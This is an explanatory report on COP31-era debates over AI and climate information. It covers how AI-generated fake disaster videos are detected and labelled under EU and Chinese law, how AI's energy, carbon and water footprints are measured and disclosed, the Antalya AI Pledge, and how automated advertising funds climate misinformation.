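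Detection tools look for statistical traces of AI generation. One of them, Hive Moderation, rated the San Francisco video 99.6 percent likely to be AI-generated. That number is the tool's own estimate for one clip and doesn't show how often the tool is wrong. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of generated clips and wrongly flags 2 percent of real ones. If 100 of 1,000 flood clips are generated, it flags 95 of them along with 18 real clips, so about one accusation in six is false. If only ten are generated, it flags nine or ten of them along with about 20 real clips, and two thirds of the accusations are false. (These error rates are invented.)

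A video supposedly showed the bodies of victims of the 2026 floods in Assam, India, but people had staged it for the camera more than two weeks before the floods. No AI detector would have caught it. Borkotoky advises first checking whether any news outlet reported the event and when the clip first appeared, and using a detector last.

### Faster official warnings

An early, easily recognised warning helps residents more than a correction the next day. Many countries can send an alert to every phone connected to the masts in a given area, without needing anyone's number or an app. Sending the alert takes seconds, but officials usually need longer to decide whether the danger is real and agree on the wording. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, suggests that chatbots could help officials communicate in a disaster, provided that people take the messages seriously.

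Issuing warnings quickly has a drawback, because people react more slowly to the next warning if the storm turns away. Alerts also fail if phone masts have lost power, and a collapsing glacier may leave only minutes to send one.

People can also fake official warnings. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) describes a series of viral videos with made-up severe weather alerts for individual US states. An alert sent through the phone's emergency system is much harder to fake than a video of a forecaster, so it helps if residents know which channel their government uses. In Jamaica, the minister Dana Morris Dixon, who had seen many fakes in her WhatsApp groups, urged people to "listen to the official channels".

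### Laws on marking synthetic content

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark images, video, audio and text so that software can recognise them as artificial. The marks must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. People who use AI professionally to make a deepfake, which includes a realistic fake of an existing place or event, must disclose that it is artificial. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

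These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. Under that deal, the grace period has only just ended, so there is hardly any experience of enforcement.

The Act has two gaps that matter in a disaster. The duty to disclose doesn't apply to someone who makes a fake image or video of a flood for private amusement, and platforms don't have to preserve or display the generator's mark. The Digital Services Act partly fills the second gap by listing prominent labels on deepfakes as one way the largest platforms can reduce systemic risks.

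China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require providers of AI generators to add a visible label and a metadata record to the output. Platforms must check uploads for that record. They must tell viewers that a clip is AI-generated if they find the record, possibly AI-generated if they find only the user's declaration, and suspected to be AI-generated if they find only other traces. The rules also forbid people to remove the marks maliciously. But a provider may supply a version without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, and a foreign generator might not add the record that Chinese platforms look for.

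Neither law would have helped with the Tbilisi video or the old storm compilations, which contained real footage. The coverage of the Priorities doesn't mention a request to mark synthetic content. A company that makes a video generator could still cover marking in the assessment the co-chairs ask for, by uploading marked clips to the main platforms and publishing how many keep their marks.

### When people dismiss real footage as fake

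Once viewers know that anyone can generate footage of a flood, they may stop believing real footage. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the advantage this gives to dishonest people the "liar's dividend". A dam operator could, for example, dismiss a genuine video of a cracked wall as AI-generated.

In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained support when participants had read about it, but not when they had seen it on video. The video result is mildly reassuring, but the experiments took place before tools like Sora made convincing fake video easy to produce.

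Fact-checkers acting in good faith can also disagree about whether a clip is real. A video of an elephant pulling a man from floodwater circulated as a scene from Nepal. Atkinson traced it to early August and treated it as a real incident in India. Borkotoky reports that another fact-checking team found no news of such a rescue, noticed physically impossible details and concluded that the clip was AI-generated. Both agreed that it didn't show Nepal, which was enough to correct the claim, but a rescue coordinator would also need to know whether the man was real.

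General advice to distrust disaster videos could also do harm. Atkinson found that much of the Nepal footage was authentic, and a shaky clip from a cut-off village may be the first evidence that people there need help. A resident deciding whether to leave can safely ignore every video and follow the official warning. Rescuers, however, have to check the clips, and each convincing fake takes up their time.

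## What is known about AI's own climate footprint

Researchers can estimate fairly well how much electricity the world's data centres use. They know much less about AI's share and very little about most individual models, because the companies that have the data publish few figures and define them differently. The co-chairs therefore want AI companies to disclose their energy use and their carbon, water and land footprints. EcoPortal's *La COP31 advierte que el éxito climático exige regular la tecnología* (2026) lists all of these except land.

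### What the four measures count

Most of the energy discussed in this section is electricity. One watt-hour (Wh) keeps a 10-watt LED bulb lit for six minutes. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household electricity bills, and a billion kilowatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh), the usual unit for a whole country's electricity use.

A carbon footprint is the mass of greenhouse gases a system causes to be emitted, expressed as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. For a data centre, it includes emissions from the power plants that supply it and, in broader estimates, from making its chips and concrete.

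A water footprint can mean withdrawal, which is all the water a site takes in, or consumption, which is the part that doesn't return to the local river or aquifer. Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, so they consume much of what they withdraw.

The land footprint is the area of the site and, in broader definitions, of the power plants, power lines and mines that supply it. Reducing one footprint can increase another. A company that switches from gas to solar power lowers its carbon footprint but needs more land, and one that stops cooling by evaporating water usually needs more electricity.

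### Choices that change the result

A developer can count only the electricity a model uses to answer questions, or also include the electricity used to train it. Training happens before release, so the training electricity assigned to each answer depends on how many answers the model gives before the developer retires it, which nobody knows in advance.

A per-prompt figure helps users judge whether asking a chatbot a question does much harm. Power grid planners have little use for it because they need the total for a site or company, which can rise steeply while the per-prompt figure falls.

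The AI chips do most of the computing, but the servers around them also contain ordinary processors and memory. Some servers stand idle to provide spare capacity at busy times. The building also needs cooling. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the electricity that enters the site divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. At a PUE of 1.2, the site uses an extra 0.2 kWh for every kilowatt-hour of computing.

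The largest differences in carbon figures come from how companies count purchased clean power. The owner of a wind farm can sell a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, and the buyer may then count the same amount of its own electricity as carbon-free, even if its local grid was running on gas at the time. Accountants call this the market-based method. The location-based method ignores certificates and uses the average emissions of the local grid. For its 2023 financial year, Microsoft reported about 8.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from electricity by the location-based method and about 0.4 million by the market-based method.

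A long-term contract that lets a developer finance a new wind farm reduces emissions, but the location-based figure leaves out the buyer's contribution. The market-based figure includes it, but also counts a certificate from a dam that has run since the 1960s in much the same way, even though buying that certificate does not reduce emissions.

Reported water use has a similar problem, because coal, gas and nuclear plants also evaporate water. A data centre with dry cooling can report almost no water use even though the plant that powers it consumes a great deal, sometimes from the same river.

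### One workload, two footprints

The basic formula for carbon from electricity is:

carbon = energy for computing × overhead factor × carbon intensity of the grid

Larch, the invented chatbot from the earlier example, gives 10 million climate answers a month. The company could calculate the footprint of these answers in two ways, shown here again with invented numbers.

| | Narrow boundary | Wide boundary |
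|---|---|---|
| Energy for computing | 1,000 kWh (AI chips at work) | 2,200 kWh (whole servers, including idle ones) |
| Overhead factor | 1 (leaves out the building) | 1.2 |
| Carbon intensity | 0.05 kg per kWh (after certificates) | 0.5 kg per kWh (local grid) |
| Carbon per month | 50 kg | 1,320 kg |

The second result is 26 times the first, although the users, the answers and the machines are the same. Counting more servers multiplies the result by 2.2, the building by 1.2 and the grid by 10. Even the larger result is only about a month's emissions from three or four typical American cars.

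Water consumption varies less, but still a lot. If cooling evaporates one litre for each kilowatt-hour of computing, the month's answers consume 2,200 litres. If the power plants evaporate another three litres for each kilowatt-hour they supply, the total is 10,120 litres.

Training a model can use more energy than answering questions with it. Suppose the company used 10 million kWh to train Larch and expects 20 billion answers on all subjects before it replaces the model. Training then adds 0.5 Wh to each answer, about twice the 0.26 Wh that the answer itself uses under the wide boundary. If the company replaces Larch after half as many answers, training adds 1 Wh to each.

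### What the developers have published

Three developers published figures for a single answer in the summer of 2025, and these remain the best known.

| Developer | What it measured | Energy | Carbon | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | "Average" ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | Not given | 0.32 ml |
| Mistral, July 2025 | Answer of about a page | Not given | 1.14 g | 45 ml |
| Google, August 2025 | Median text prompt in the Gemini app | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g | 0.26 ml |

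OpenAI's numbers come from a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who didn't explain what he meant by "average" or what he had counted. Google published its method, which includes idle machines, ordinary processors and data centre overhead. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 Wh instead of 0.24 Wh. But Google used the market-based method for carbon and left out the water that power plants consume, and both choices lower the reported footprint.

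The French company Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency on a life-cycle study. Mistral is the only one of the three companies to have published a figure that includes training. Training and 18 months of use together caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. Per answer, Mistral reports 38 times as much carbon as Google and 173 times as much water. Some of the gap may come from less efficient equipment or longer answers, but much of it must come from differences in what each company counted, so readers can't use the table to choose the greener chatbot.

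These figures are also out of date. The electricity needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year, according to a trade press account by Enlit, and the companies have replaced the models they measured. Meanwhile, users are giving AI longer tasks. An agent that works on a program for hours may call a model thousands of times, so its electricity use can't be estimated from the figure for a median text prompt. None of the three developers seems to have published a comparable figure for agents.

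Company totals have different gaps. Google's data centres used 30.8 TWh in 2024, more than twice as much as in 2020, but Google doesn't report AI separately from search, video and cloud storage. Amazon has reported its cloud business together with its warehouses and delivery vans. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models largely in other companies' data centres, and neither seems to publish yearly totals for all four measures.

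Without such totals, poor numbers circulate. *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026), an Associated Press story from COP31, cites a finding by the campaign coalition CAAD that the biggest technology companies' electricity use rose 240 percent between 2022 and 2025, which would mean they used 3.4 times as much. Google's total grew by roughly half from 2022 to 2024, so it would have had to more than double in the following year to match that. Perhaps consumption rose *to* 240 percent of its 2022 level, an increase of 140 percent, which is much more plausible.

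### How much electricity data centres use

The standard source for data centres' global electricity use is the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries. In its latest full study, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer, Singh and their colleagues estimate that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* summarises these estimates. During COP31, Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) again reported a possible doubling.

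According to the IEA, that would take data centres from 1.5 percent of the world's electricity demand to about 3 percent, slightly more than Japan uses today. Data centres are spread unevenly, and in Ireland they already used 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024. A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts, while a large AI centre can draw more than 100, as much as 100,000 households use.

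The total covers all data centres, including those that store photographs and process card payments. AI's part is growing faster. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' electricity use rose 17 percent that year, compared with 3 percent for global demand, and that the agency expects AI-focused centres to triple their use by 2030. The pledge on AI at COP31 cites the IEA for a 50 percent rise in AI-focused centres' electricity use in 2025.

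Text chats account for little of this. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh each, that comes to 0.31 TWh a year, less than a thousandth of the global total. The rest of AI's share goes into training, images, video, agents and the AI features that companies build into other products. A person who stops asking a chatbot questions therefore saves very little electricity, but the industry's growth may still be harmful.

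The 950 TWh forecast depends on investment as much as on engineering. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, and planned to invest 75 percent more in 2026. Kauf (2026) of the IEA pointed out in *Key questions on energy and AI* that their spending now exceeds the world's investment in oil and gas production. If investors lose faith in AI, the forecast will be too high.

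The IEA's central estimate for 2030 has hardly changed since 2025, when *Energy demand from AI* put it at 945 TWh. The IEA also modelled faster adoption, better efficiency and a slowdown, and its scenarios for 2035 ranged from about 700 to 1,700 TWh. That range reflects the uncertainty better than the steady central estimate does.

### What the study of American data centres found

On 16 November 2026, the day the pledge was launched, Harvard researchers published an estimate of carbon emissions from 403 of the largest data centres in the United States. Borenstein and McDermott report that these centres used 82 TWh of electricity between May 2024 and April 2025, and that generating it released 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. More than half of the electricity came from fossil fuels. Francesca Dominici, the study's senior author, said the emissions were two to three times what earlier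 studies had shown.

She compared them to the emissions of Michigan or a small European country. Denmark emits about as much, but Michigan emits several times more.

Dividing the emissions by the electricity gives 0.31 kg per kWh, somewhat below the American average. Dominici and several colleagues had estimated in a 2024 preprint that the carbon intensity of a larger set of data centres was 48 percent above that average. The sites and the period differ, but a gap this wide suggests that the results depend heavily on how researchers estimate the data companies don't publish. Outside experts told the Associated Press that modelling was reasonable because those data are unavailable.

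The study's data also predate most of the current building boom. The 403 centres drew 23 megawatts each on average, which is the size of a traditional data centre. Because the study covers data centres of every kind, its results don't show AI's emissions separately.

### What the law already requires

Since 2024, the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their electricity and water use, share of renewable energy and reused heat to a European database each year. Only about a third of the expected data centres reported in the first round. The European Commission publishes totals for each country but keeps figures for individual sites confidential. Operators don't have to separate AI from other computing in their reports.

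The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document each model's energy consumption. If they don't know it, they may estimate it from the computing power they used. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. They must give the document to the EU's AI Office on request but don't have to publish it. It doesn't have to cover carbon emissions, water use or land use, and providers of most freely available models are exempt.

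California requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. State regulators set a first deadline of 10 August 2026 for emissions from the companies' own operations and the electricity they buy. An AI developer that rents computing power would normally count the resulting emissions as part of its supply chain, and California doesn't require supply-chain figures until 2027. Even then, a company such as Google could publish one total for everything it does, without separating out AI.

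A European regulator can learn how much energy a model took to train, and a Californian can look up a large company's emissions, but neither can find out how much water or land AI in particular uses. Companies would disclose this if they followed the request in the Priorities.

### Whether AI will cut emissions

Al Gore, the former US vice president, told the Associated Press that he worries less than others about AI's emissions. He cited the economist Nicholas Stern as predicting that AI will cut greenhouse gas emissions by 6 to 9 percent by 2030. Stern and his colleagues were more careful in their 2025 paper, estimating that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, which is roughly Gore's percentage but five years later. Their estimate covers electricity, meat and dairy, and cars, and much of the saving depends on their assumptions about how much AI will speed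 up the adoption of products such as electric cars and plant-based protein.

The IEA's *AI and climate change*, a chapter of its 2025 report, gives a lower estimate. If industries widely adopted existing AI applications, they could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 percent in 2035, though the agency warned that nothing guarantees such adoption. Obstacles remained a year later. According to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, only 10 percent of the world's electricity consumption falls under policies for open electricity data. Developers would need such data to train systems that balance a grid.

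Savings of this size would far exceed the emissions from data centres. If data centres used 950 TWh in 2030, at 0.4 kg of emissions per kWh, they would emit 380 million tonnes, less than 1 percent of the global total. AI would need to achieve only about an eighth of the savings in Stern's lower estimate to offset all of these emissions, including those unrelated to AI.

The AI that saves emissions may not be the AI that causes most of them. In *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), a report for campaign groups, the analyst Ketan Joshi collected prominent claims about AI's climate benefits. Most concerned older, specialised systems, such as those that classify images, which need little electricity. He found no case in which a consumer tool like ChatGPT or Gemini had led to substantial and verifiable emissions cuts. If he is right, society could have most of the benefits without most of the new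 data centres, and it makes no sense to subtract the emissions AI saves from the emissions it causes.

In a 2023 test by Google and American Airlines, pilots on 70 flights used forecasts from a specialised AI system to avoid the layers of air in which aircraft leave contrails, the ice clouds that trap heat. The researchers measured the results against comparable flights, which is rare. Satellite images showed 54 percent fewer contrails, but the flights that changed altitude burned about 2 percent more fuel.

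Only 26 percent of the claims Joshi examined cited published academic research, and 36 percent cited nothing. Weak evidence doesn't make a claim false, and Joshi wrote for organisations that campaign against fossil fuels. His point about chatbots may also become outdated. A general-purpose model could help a chemist find a better battery material, though it would be hard to say how much of the eventual emissions saving to attribute to the model. But the burden of proof lies with companies that use future benefits to justify present emissions. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, said in Antalya that "claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now."

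Waste heat is a more modest benefit, and easier to check. The IEA estimates that data centres could heat around 10 percent of European homes by 2030 if cities fully connect them to district heating. Few cities have done so. The heat is most useful in winter and close to the site, but companies often build where land is cheap and few people live nearby.

The industry has mostly responded to the emissions figures with predictions and targets. Caleb Max, president of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, told the Associated Press that AI will solve the data centres' energy problems and advance climate science, and that fears about energy and water "may be overblown". Amazon pointed to a new target to cut the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65 percent between 2019 and 2030, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026), published by the Bangladeshi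 site bdnews24. This target limits emissions per kilowatt-hour, not total emissions, so Amazon could meet it and still emit as much as in 2019 if its electricity use grew to 2.9 times the 2019 level.

### The Antalya AI Pledge

The Turkish presidency of COP31 had its own text on AI and the climate, the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge, which readers can easily confuse with the Priorities. World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) reported that the presidency published the pledge on 27 October 2026 and invited countries and organisations to sign it. The presidency launched it with the ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies, on 16 November, three days after the launch of the Priorities. The conference's negotiators did not negotiate the pledge, although the Associated Press attributed it to them.

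Signatories of COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* promise action in four areas: powering AI infrastructure sustainably, designing and buying AI responsibly, supporting the assessment and reporting of AI's environmental impacts, and helping developing countries use AI for climate action. The pledge lists examples for each area but gives no figures. It describes its aims as "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and creates "no new obligations".

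The pledge is weaker on disclosure than the Priorities. Companies that sign it promise to support reporting, for example by helping to share data where national law allows it, but they don't promise to publish their own footprints. The closest commitment is in an annex for governments. There, a country can tick a box to "progressively request" that AI providers disclose energy and environmental data, or another to start a national inventory of the energy use and emissions of digital technology, but it can sign without ticking either.

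The pledge refers signatories to common guidelines for assessing AI's environmental impact, which the Priorities seem to lack. The ITU published these guidelines as L.1801 in February 2026, and ITU (2026) calls them the first international guidelines for measuring AI's full footprint. An AI company responding to the co-chairs' request could use the same guidelines, so that readers would know what its figures include.

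Türkiye's industry minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, said the pledge had 80 endorsements and 271 specific commitments by the morning of the launch (Anadolu Ajansı, *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt*, 2026). The number of endorsements soon reached 90, but only nine came from countries. Eight of these were small countries, and the ninth, South Korea, was the only large user of AI among them. South Korea decided to join only four days before the launch, after talks between ministries (Kim, *한국도 ‘AI 서약’ 동참키로… 국제사회에 의사 전달*, 2026).

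China's Alibaba was the only big technology company to sign. *COP31, intelligenza artificiale e data center* (Radicioni, 2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic among those that didn't. Most of those asked about it didn't reply, so their reasons are unknown. The text would have required little of them, but the US government had withdrawn from the UN climate process and was promoting both AI and fossil fuels, which may have made signing in Antalya look like a political gesture.

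Kacır said that Türkiye, the COP31 host, wants at least one gigawatt of data-centre capacity by 2030 and aims to cover at least 60 percent of the electricity from low-carbon sources through long-term contracts. Türkiye could meet that target, get the other 40 percent from coal, and still increase the share of clean power for AI, as the pledge suggests.

The ITU promises tracking at each COP until 2030, "ensuring accountability and momentum". Under the pledge itself, signatories are to take stock of their *collective* progress, starting at COP32, so no one would have to name a company or country that did nothing. The pledge stays open for signature until COP32.

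### The case against full disclosure

AI companies have a real commercial reason not to publish their energy use. A rival who knows how much energy an answer takes can estimate what it costs to produce and how far the company could cut its prices. From the energy used in training, a rival can estimate roughly how much computing power went into a model. This is a reason not to publish figures for each model soon after its release, but a much weaker reason to withhold a yearly total for the whole company, because rivals can't tell from a total whether the energy use reflects a model's size or its popularity. Google and Mistral published more detailed figures than that in 2025, apparently without harm to their business.

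Security is a weaker objection. An attacker might want to know which sites matter most, and hourly electricity data could reveal when a company is training a new model. But a large data centre is conspicuous and has planning documents and a grid connection, and the Harvard researchers studied 403 of them with the data available. An attacker would learn almost nothing new from annual regional totals. These totals would still be useful to residents, because water shortages are local and residents can't tell from a global figure whether a company is drawing on a dry river basin.

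The strongest of the three objections is that averages mislead, as the Larch example shows. A company can publish a true figure for its median prompt and leave readers thinking its whole business has an equally small footprint. A more careful competitor that counts the building, the local grid and the power plants' water will look far worse, which may discourage it from disclosing as much again. Companies could address this by publishing their total next to the figure per prompt, carbon by both methods, and water with and without power generation. Auditors could check the more sensitive numbers, as they already do for financial accounts.

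Secrecy has also hurt the companies themselves. In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated, from what little was public, that a ChatGPT request took about 3 Wh, and journalists repeated for years that a request used ten times as much electricity as a Google search. In early 2025 the research group Epoch AI recalculated the figure at about 0.3 Wh, close to the number Altman gave a few months later. Chips and models had improved in the meantime, so de Vries's estimate may have been right when he made it, but OpenAI had the data to correct it all along.

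## Advertising and funding

The Global Initiative supported a charter on advertising alongside its recommendations on AI because advertising pays for much of what people read and watch online, including false claims about the climate. The United Nations' *Advertising, Artificial Intelligence and the Global Information Crisis* (2026), an issue brief written with the Conscious Advertising Network (CAN), explains how AI and advertising are connected. Owners of junk websites fill them with AI-generated text, and advertising makes the sites profitable. Brands use AI to decide where their advertisements go. AI search summaries reduce newspapers' readership and therefore their advertising income.

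Some AI companies have begun to sell advertising because they need the income. The UN and CAN conclude that advertisers have "significant leverage" over the design of AI products, but experience with social media casts doubt on this. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook in protest at hate speech. Its revenue for that quarter was still 22 percent higher than a year earlier, because millions of smaller firms kept buying advertisements. A chatbot that has just started to sell advertisements has fewer advertisers, so each may have more influence for now.

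### How an automated advertisement reaches a page

Brands buy much of their online advertising in auctions that take place while a page loads:

1. A brand gives its agency a budget and describes the people it wants to reach, such as homeowners interested in heating.
2. The agency enters these instructions into a demand-side platform, which is software that bids for advertising space on many sites.
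3. Someone opens a web page. The site's own selling software, called a supply-side platform, sends details of the empty space and the visitor to an advertising exchange.
4. The exchange runs an auction, and the winner's advertisement appears a fraction of a second later.

A brand advertising online chooses an audience and a maximum price, but usually not the pages where its advertisement appears. If a homeowner who has been looking at heat pumps opens a site that calls global warming a hoax, software may bid for the space on the brand's behalf because of who the visitor is. The brand's agency later reports how many people saw the advertisement and how many clicked on it. Even if the agency also lists the websites, the brand can't tell which articles the advertisement appeared beside.

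Dishonest sellers can give a false web address in an ad auction, and intermediaries can resell ad space before a brand buys it. Since 2017, websites have been able to publish a file, ads.txt, that lists who may sell their ad space. This makes it harder to impersonate a newspaper, but a site can still use its own name to sell ad space beside falsehoods. On a social network, one company runs the auction, owns the page and measures the results, so brands have to trust its figures.

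### Where €100,000 goes

Suppose a heat pump manufacturer spends €100,000 in these auctions. The amounts are invented.

| Recipient | Amount | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | €7,000 | €93,000 |
| Demand-side platform, audience data and checks on placement | €18,000 | €75,000 |
| Exchange and supply-side platform | €15,000 | €60,000 |
| Websites | €60,000 | €0 |

At €3 per thousand advertisements, the last €60,000 pays for 20 million of them. If they appear on 40,000 websites, the average site receives €1.50, which is too little for anyone at the company to investigate it. If 2 percent of the money goes to sites that publish climate change denial, those sites receive €1,200. The manufacturer would hardly notice that amount, but 1,000 similar campaigns would pay the sites €1.2 million.

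The number of websites is realistic. In 2023 the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, studied $123 million of spending by 21 companies and found that the average campaign ran on 44,000 sites. About 15 percent of the money went to "made for advertising" sites, which exist mainly to show advertisements. The United Nations cites an estimate that 8.5 percent of advertising views worldwide are invalid, for example because bots generate them. At that rate, the heat pump company would pay for 1.7 million invalid views.

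### How cheap text and video change the incentive

A website owner who cares only about money will publish an article if it is likely to earn more than it costs. On a page with four advertisements at €3 per thousand views each, each reader earns the owner 1.2 cents. An article that costs €50 to write therefore needs about 4,200 readers to break even, while one that a language model writes for one cent needs only one reader.

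The owner can then publish thousands of articles and see which ones attract readers. Checking the facts would cost far more than generating the text. The owner doesn't need an opinion about the climate, and might call warming a hoax in one article and predict human extinction by 2035 in another. Platforms that share advertising income with popular accounts create a similar incentive for video, which may be one reason people made so many fake clips of Hurricane Melissa.

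In 2023 NewsGuard found advertisements from 141 well-known brands on AI-written sites, and Google had placed more than 90 percent of them. The UN and CAN give the example of Channel3Now, which they describe as an AI-generated news site. In 2024 it falsely identified the attacker in Southport, England, as an asylum seeker, and riots followed. Neither example is about the climate.

There is better evidence of advertising beside climate denial on YouTube, whose owner, Google, has had a rule against it since 2021. In 2023 the campaign coalition CAAD and a partner organisation found advertisements on 100 videos that they believed broke the rule. Even at €5 per thousand views, the videos' 18 million or so views would have earned only €90,000, shared between YouTube and the videos' creators. Advertising can support someone who produces falsehoods cheaply, but sums like this don't explain why well-funded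 organisations spread climate denial.

### What the charter asks for

CAN and CAAD launched the Charter for Climate Information Integrity in Advertising on Friday 13 November 2026. UN News reported the launch that day, in a story republished by Global Issues. Sustainability Online had given the date as 14 November in an advance notice. The later date may refer to a public presentation, since the Global Initiative had scheduled a pavilion session on climate information for the 14th.

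In April, the UN was still calling the draft the Charter for Accountable Climate Advertising, and described it as a way to carry out the Belém Declaration. In the text published by COP30, the Declaration's signatories promise "policies on advertising transparency", but they can't keep that promise without the companies that buy and sell the advertisements.

The Media Leader's *UN-backed charter seeks to help brands stop funding climate disinformation* (2026) counts six recommended actions. IANS describes four requests:

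- transparency across the supply chain, so that advertisers can see where their advertisements appear, with protection for users' privacy
- verification of all advertisers on digital platforms
- action on greenwashing
- public disclosure by advertising companies of their relationships with fossil fuel companies

The remaining actions may include support for journalism, which the UN and CAN mention when they explain the charter's purpose, but this is a guess.

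Supply-chain transparency would help the heat pump company most. The company could match each payment to a page without learning who had read it, and stop paying for ads on the worst sites. Some evidence suggests that brands use such information. About a year after the American study, a follow-up found that the share of spending going to "made for advertising" sites had fallen from 15 percent to about 6 percent.

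Some brands overreact by keeping their advertisements away from upsetting subjects altogether, and the UN and CAN report that climate coverage loses income as a result. For example, a company that blocked every page containing the word "wildfire" would avoid some conspiracy theories but also stop funding local newspapers that report evacuation routes.

Verification means a platform checks who is paying for an advertisement. This makes it harder for a lobby group to pose as a citizens' movement, but it doesn't affect an oil company that advertises under its own name. Meta said it had verified 55 percent of its advertisers in 2024 and expected to reach 70 percent in 2025. Meta has a financial reason to go slowly, since it has acknowledged that scam advertisements once brought in 3 to 4 percent of its revenue.

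The request on greenwashing overlaps with EU rules that were due to apply from September 2026. These rules forbid companies from making vague claims such as "eco-friendly" without proof, or from calling a product climate neutral because they have bought carbon offsets. The charter could matter more in countries without such rules, if companies there follow it voluntarily.

COP31 itself illustrates the case for disclosing fossil fuel clients. Jordan (2026), in *Fossil Fuel-Tied PR Agency Supporting U.N. Climate Conference*, reported that the public relations agency Teneo was advising the conference's organisers despite its close ties to the fossil fuel industry. Two years earlier, Teneo had promoted Azerbaijan, the host of COP29, as a climate champion while the country was expanding its oil and gas production. Disclosure would let people who read the agency's work take its other clients into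 account, without forbidding such contracts.

### Who has signed and how the industry has responded

The launch coverage names no brand, agency or platform that has signed the charter. The charter may not be open for signature, since The Media Leader describes it as a practical guide for brands. CAN has more than 200 members, but membership doesn't show that they follow the charter.

Earlier campaigns suggest which requests the industry will accept. In 2021, Sky, British Gas, Virgin Media O2 and divisions of four large advertising groups (Omnicom, IPG, Havas and Dentsu) signed an open letter from CAAD, according to Campaign Asia. It asked Meta, Google, Twitter, TikTok and Reddit to stop people from making money from climate misinformation, so the signatories were asking other companies to change. At COP30, Brazilian campaigners presented a commitment letter for digital advertising that was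 closer to the charter, because it was meant for advertisers as well as platforms. COP30 lists the letter among the documents from the event, and SDG News reports that advertisers were in the audience.

Brands have their own reasons to want transparency. In its *Global Media Charter* (2023), the World Federation of Advertisers demanded that "every dollar we invest should be measurable" along the whole supply chain. Parts of the industry also accept action on greenwashing. The climate news outlet Drilled reports that the industry body Ad Net Zero welcomed an effort to teach American advertisers about the risks of misleading environmental claims.

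Agencies have much more to lose from disclosing their fossil fuel clients. Two months before the launch, Ormesher (2026) reported in *Advertising Contracts with Big Oil Hit Record High* that agencies had more contracts with oil companies than ever before. Campaigners told her that agencies were "nowhere close" to giving up these clients. An agency could therefore claim to support the charter by helping its clients track their spending, without disclosing its oil contracts.

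### Whether such schemes amount to boycotts

Critics argue that advertisers who jointly decide which content is acceptable are organising a boycott that can ruin a lawful publisher. US competition law generally lets a company refuse to advertise on a site for almost any reason, but companies that agree to refuse together may break it.

In August 2024 the social network X sued the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) and several of its members, including the Danish wind power company Ørsted. It accused them of organising an illegal boycott through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, a WFA project that set common standards for harmful content. The WFA closed the project within days, before any court had ruled, and said that it lacked the resources to continue. A lawsuit can therefore end such a project even if the project is legal.

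In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission allowed Omnicom to buy IPG on the condition that the merged company would not steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views, unless an individual client asked it to. Divisions of both companies had signed CAAD's letter in 2021.

CAN and CAAD can reply that transparency does not involve an agreement to refuse anyone. The heat pump company would learn where its money went and decide for itself, and a competitor with the same information could decide differently. A brand that unknowingly pays for climate denial hasn't freely chosen to support it, and publishers' right to speak does not entitle them to a particular company's money.

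This reply is convincing for transparency, verification and disclosure. It would be weaker if the signatories agreed on a shared list of banned sites, especially if the list included opponents of particular climate policies as well as sites that invent facts. The case is less clear if hundreds of brands buy the same list from one checking company. A publisher can then lose most of its advertising without any agreement among the brands, and it may never find out why.

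### The Global Fund

The Brazilian government made the first contribution, of $1 million, to UNESCO's Global Fund for Information Integrity on Climate Change. At COP31, Germany added €2 million (about $2.2 million), according to Fabre and IANS. The Initiative urged other countries to contribute.

The grants pay for research, communication strategies and public awareness campaigns. The UNFCCC plan also lists investigative journalism, which could help uncover the payments that the advertising system hides.

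Demand far exceeds the money available. The fund had received 447 proposals from nearly 100 countries by COP30, and by June 2026 it was supporting ten projects, about 2 percent of that number. If Brazil's contribution paid for all ten, they received at most $100,000 each on average. At that amount, Germany's contribution would pay for about 22 more.

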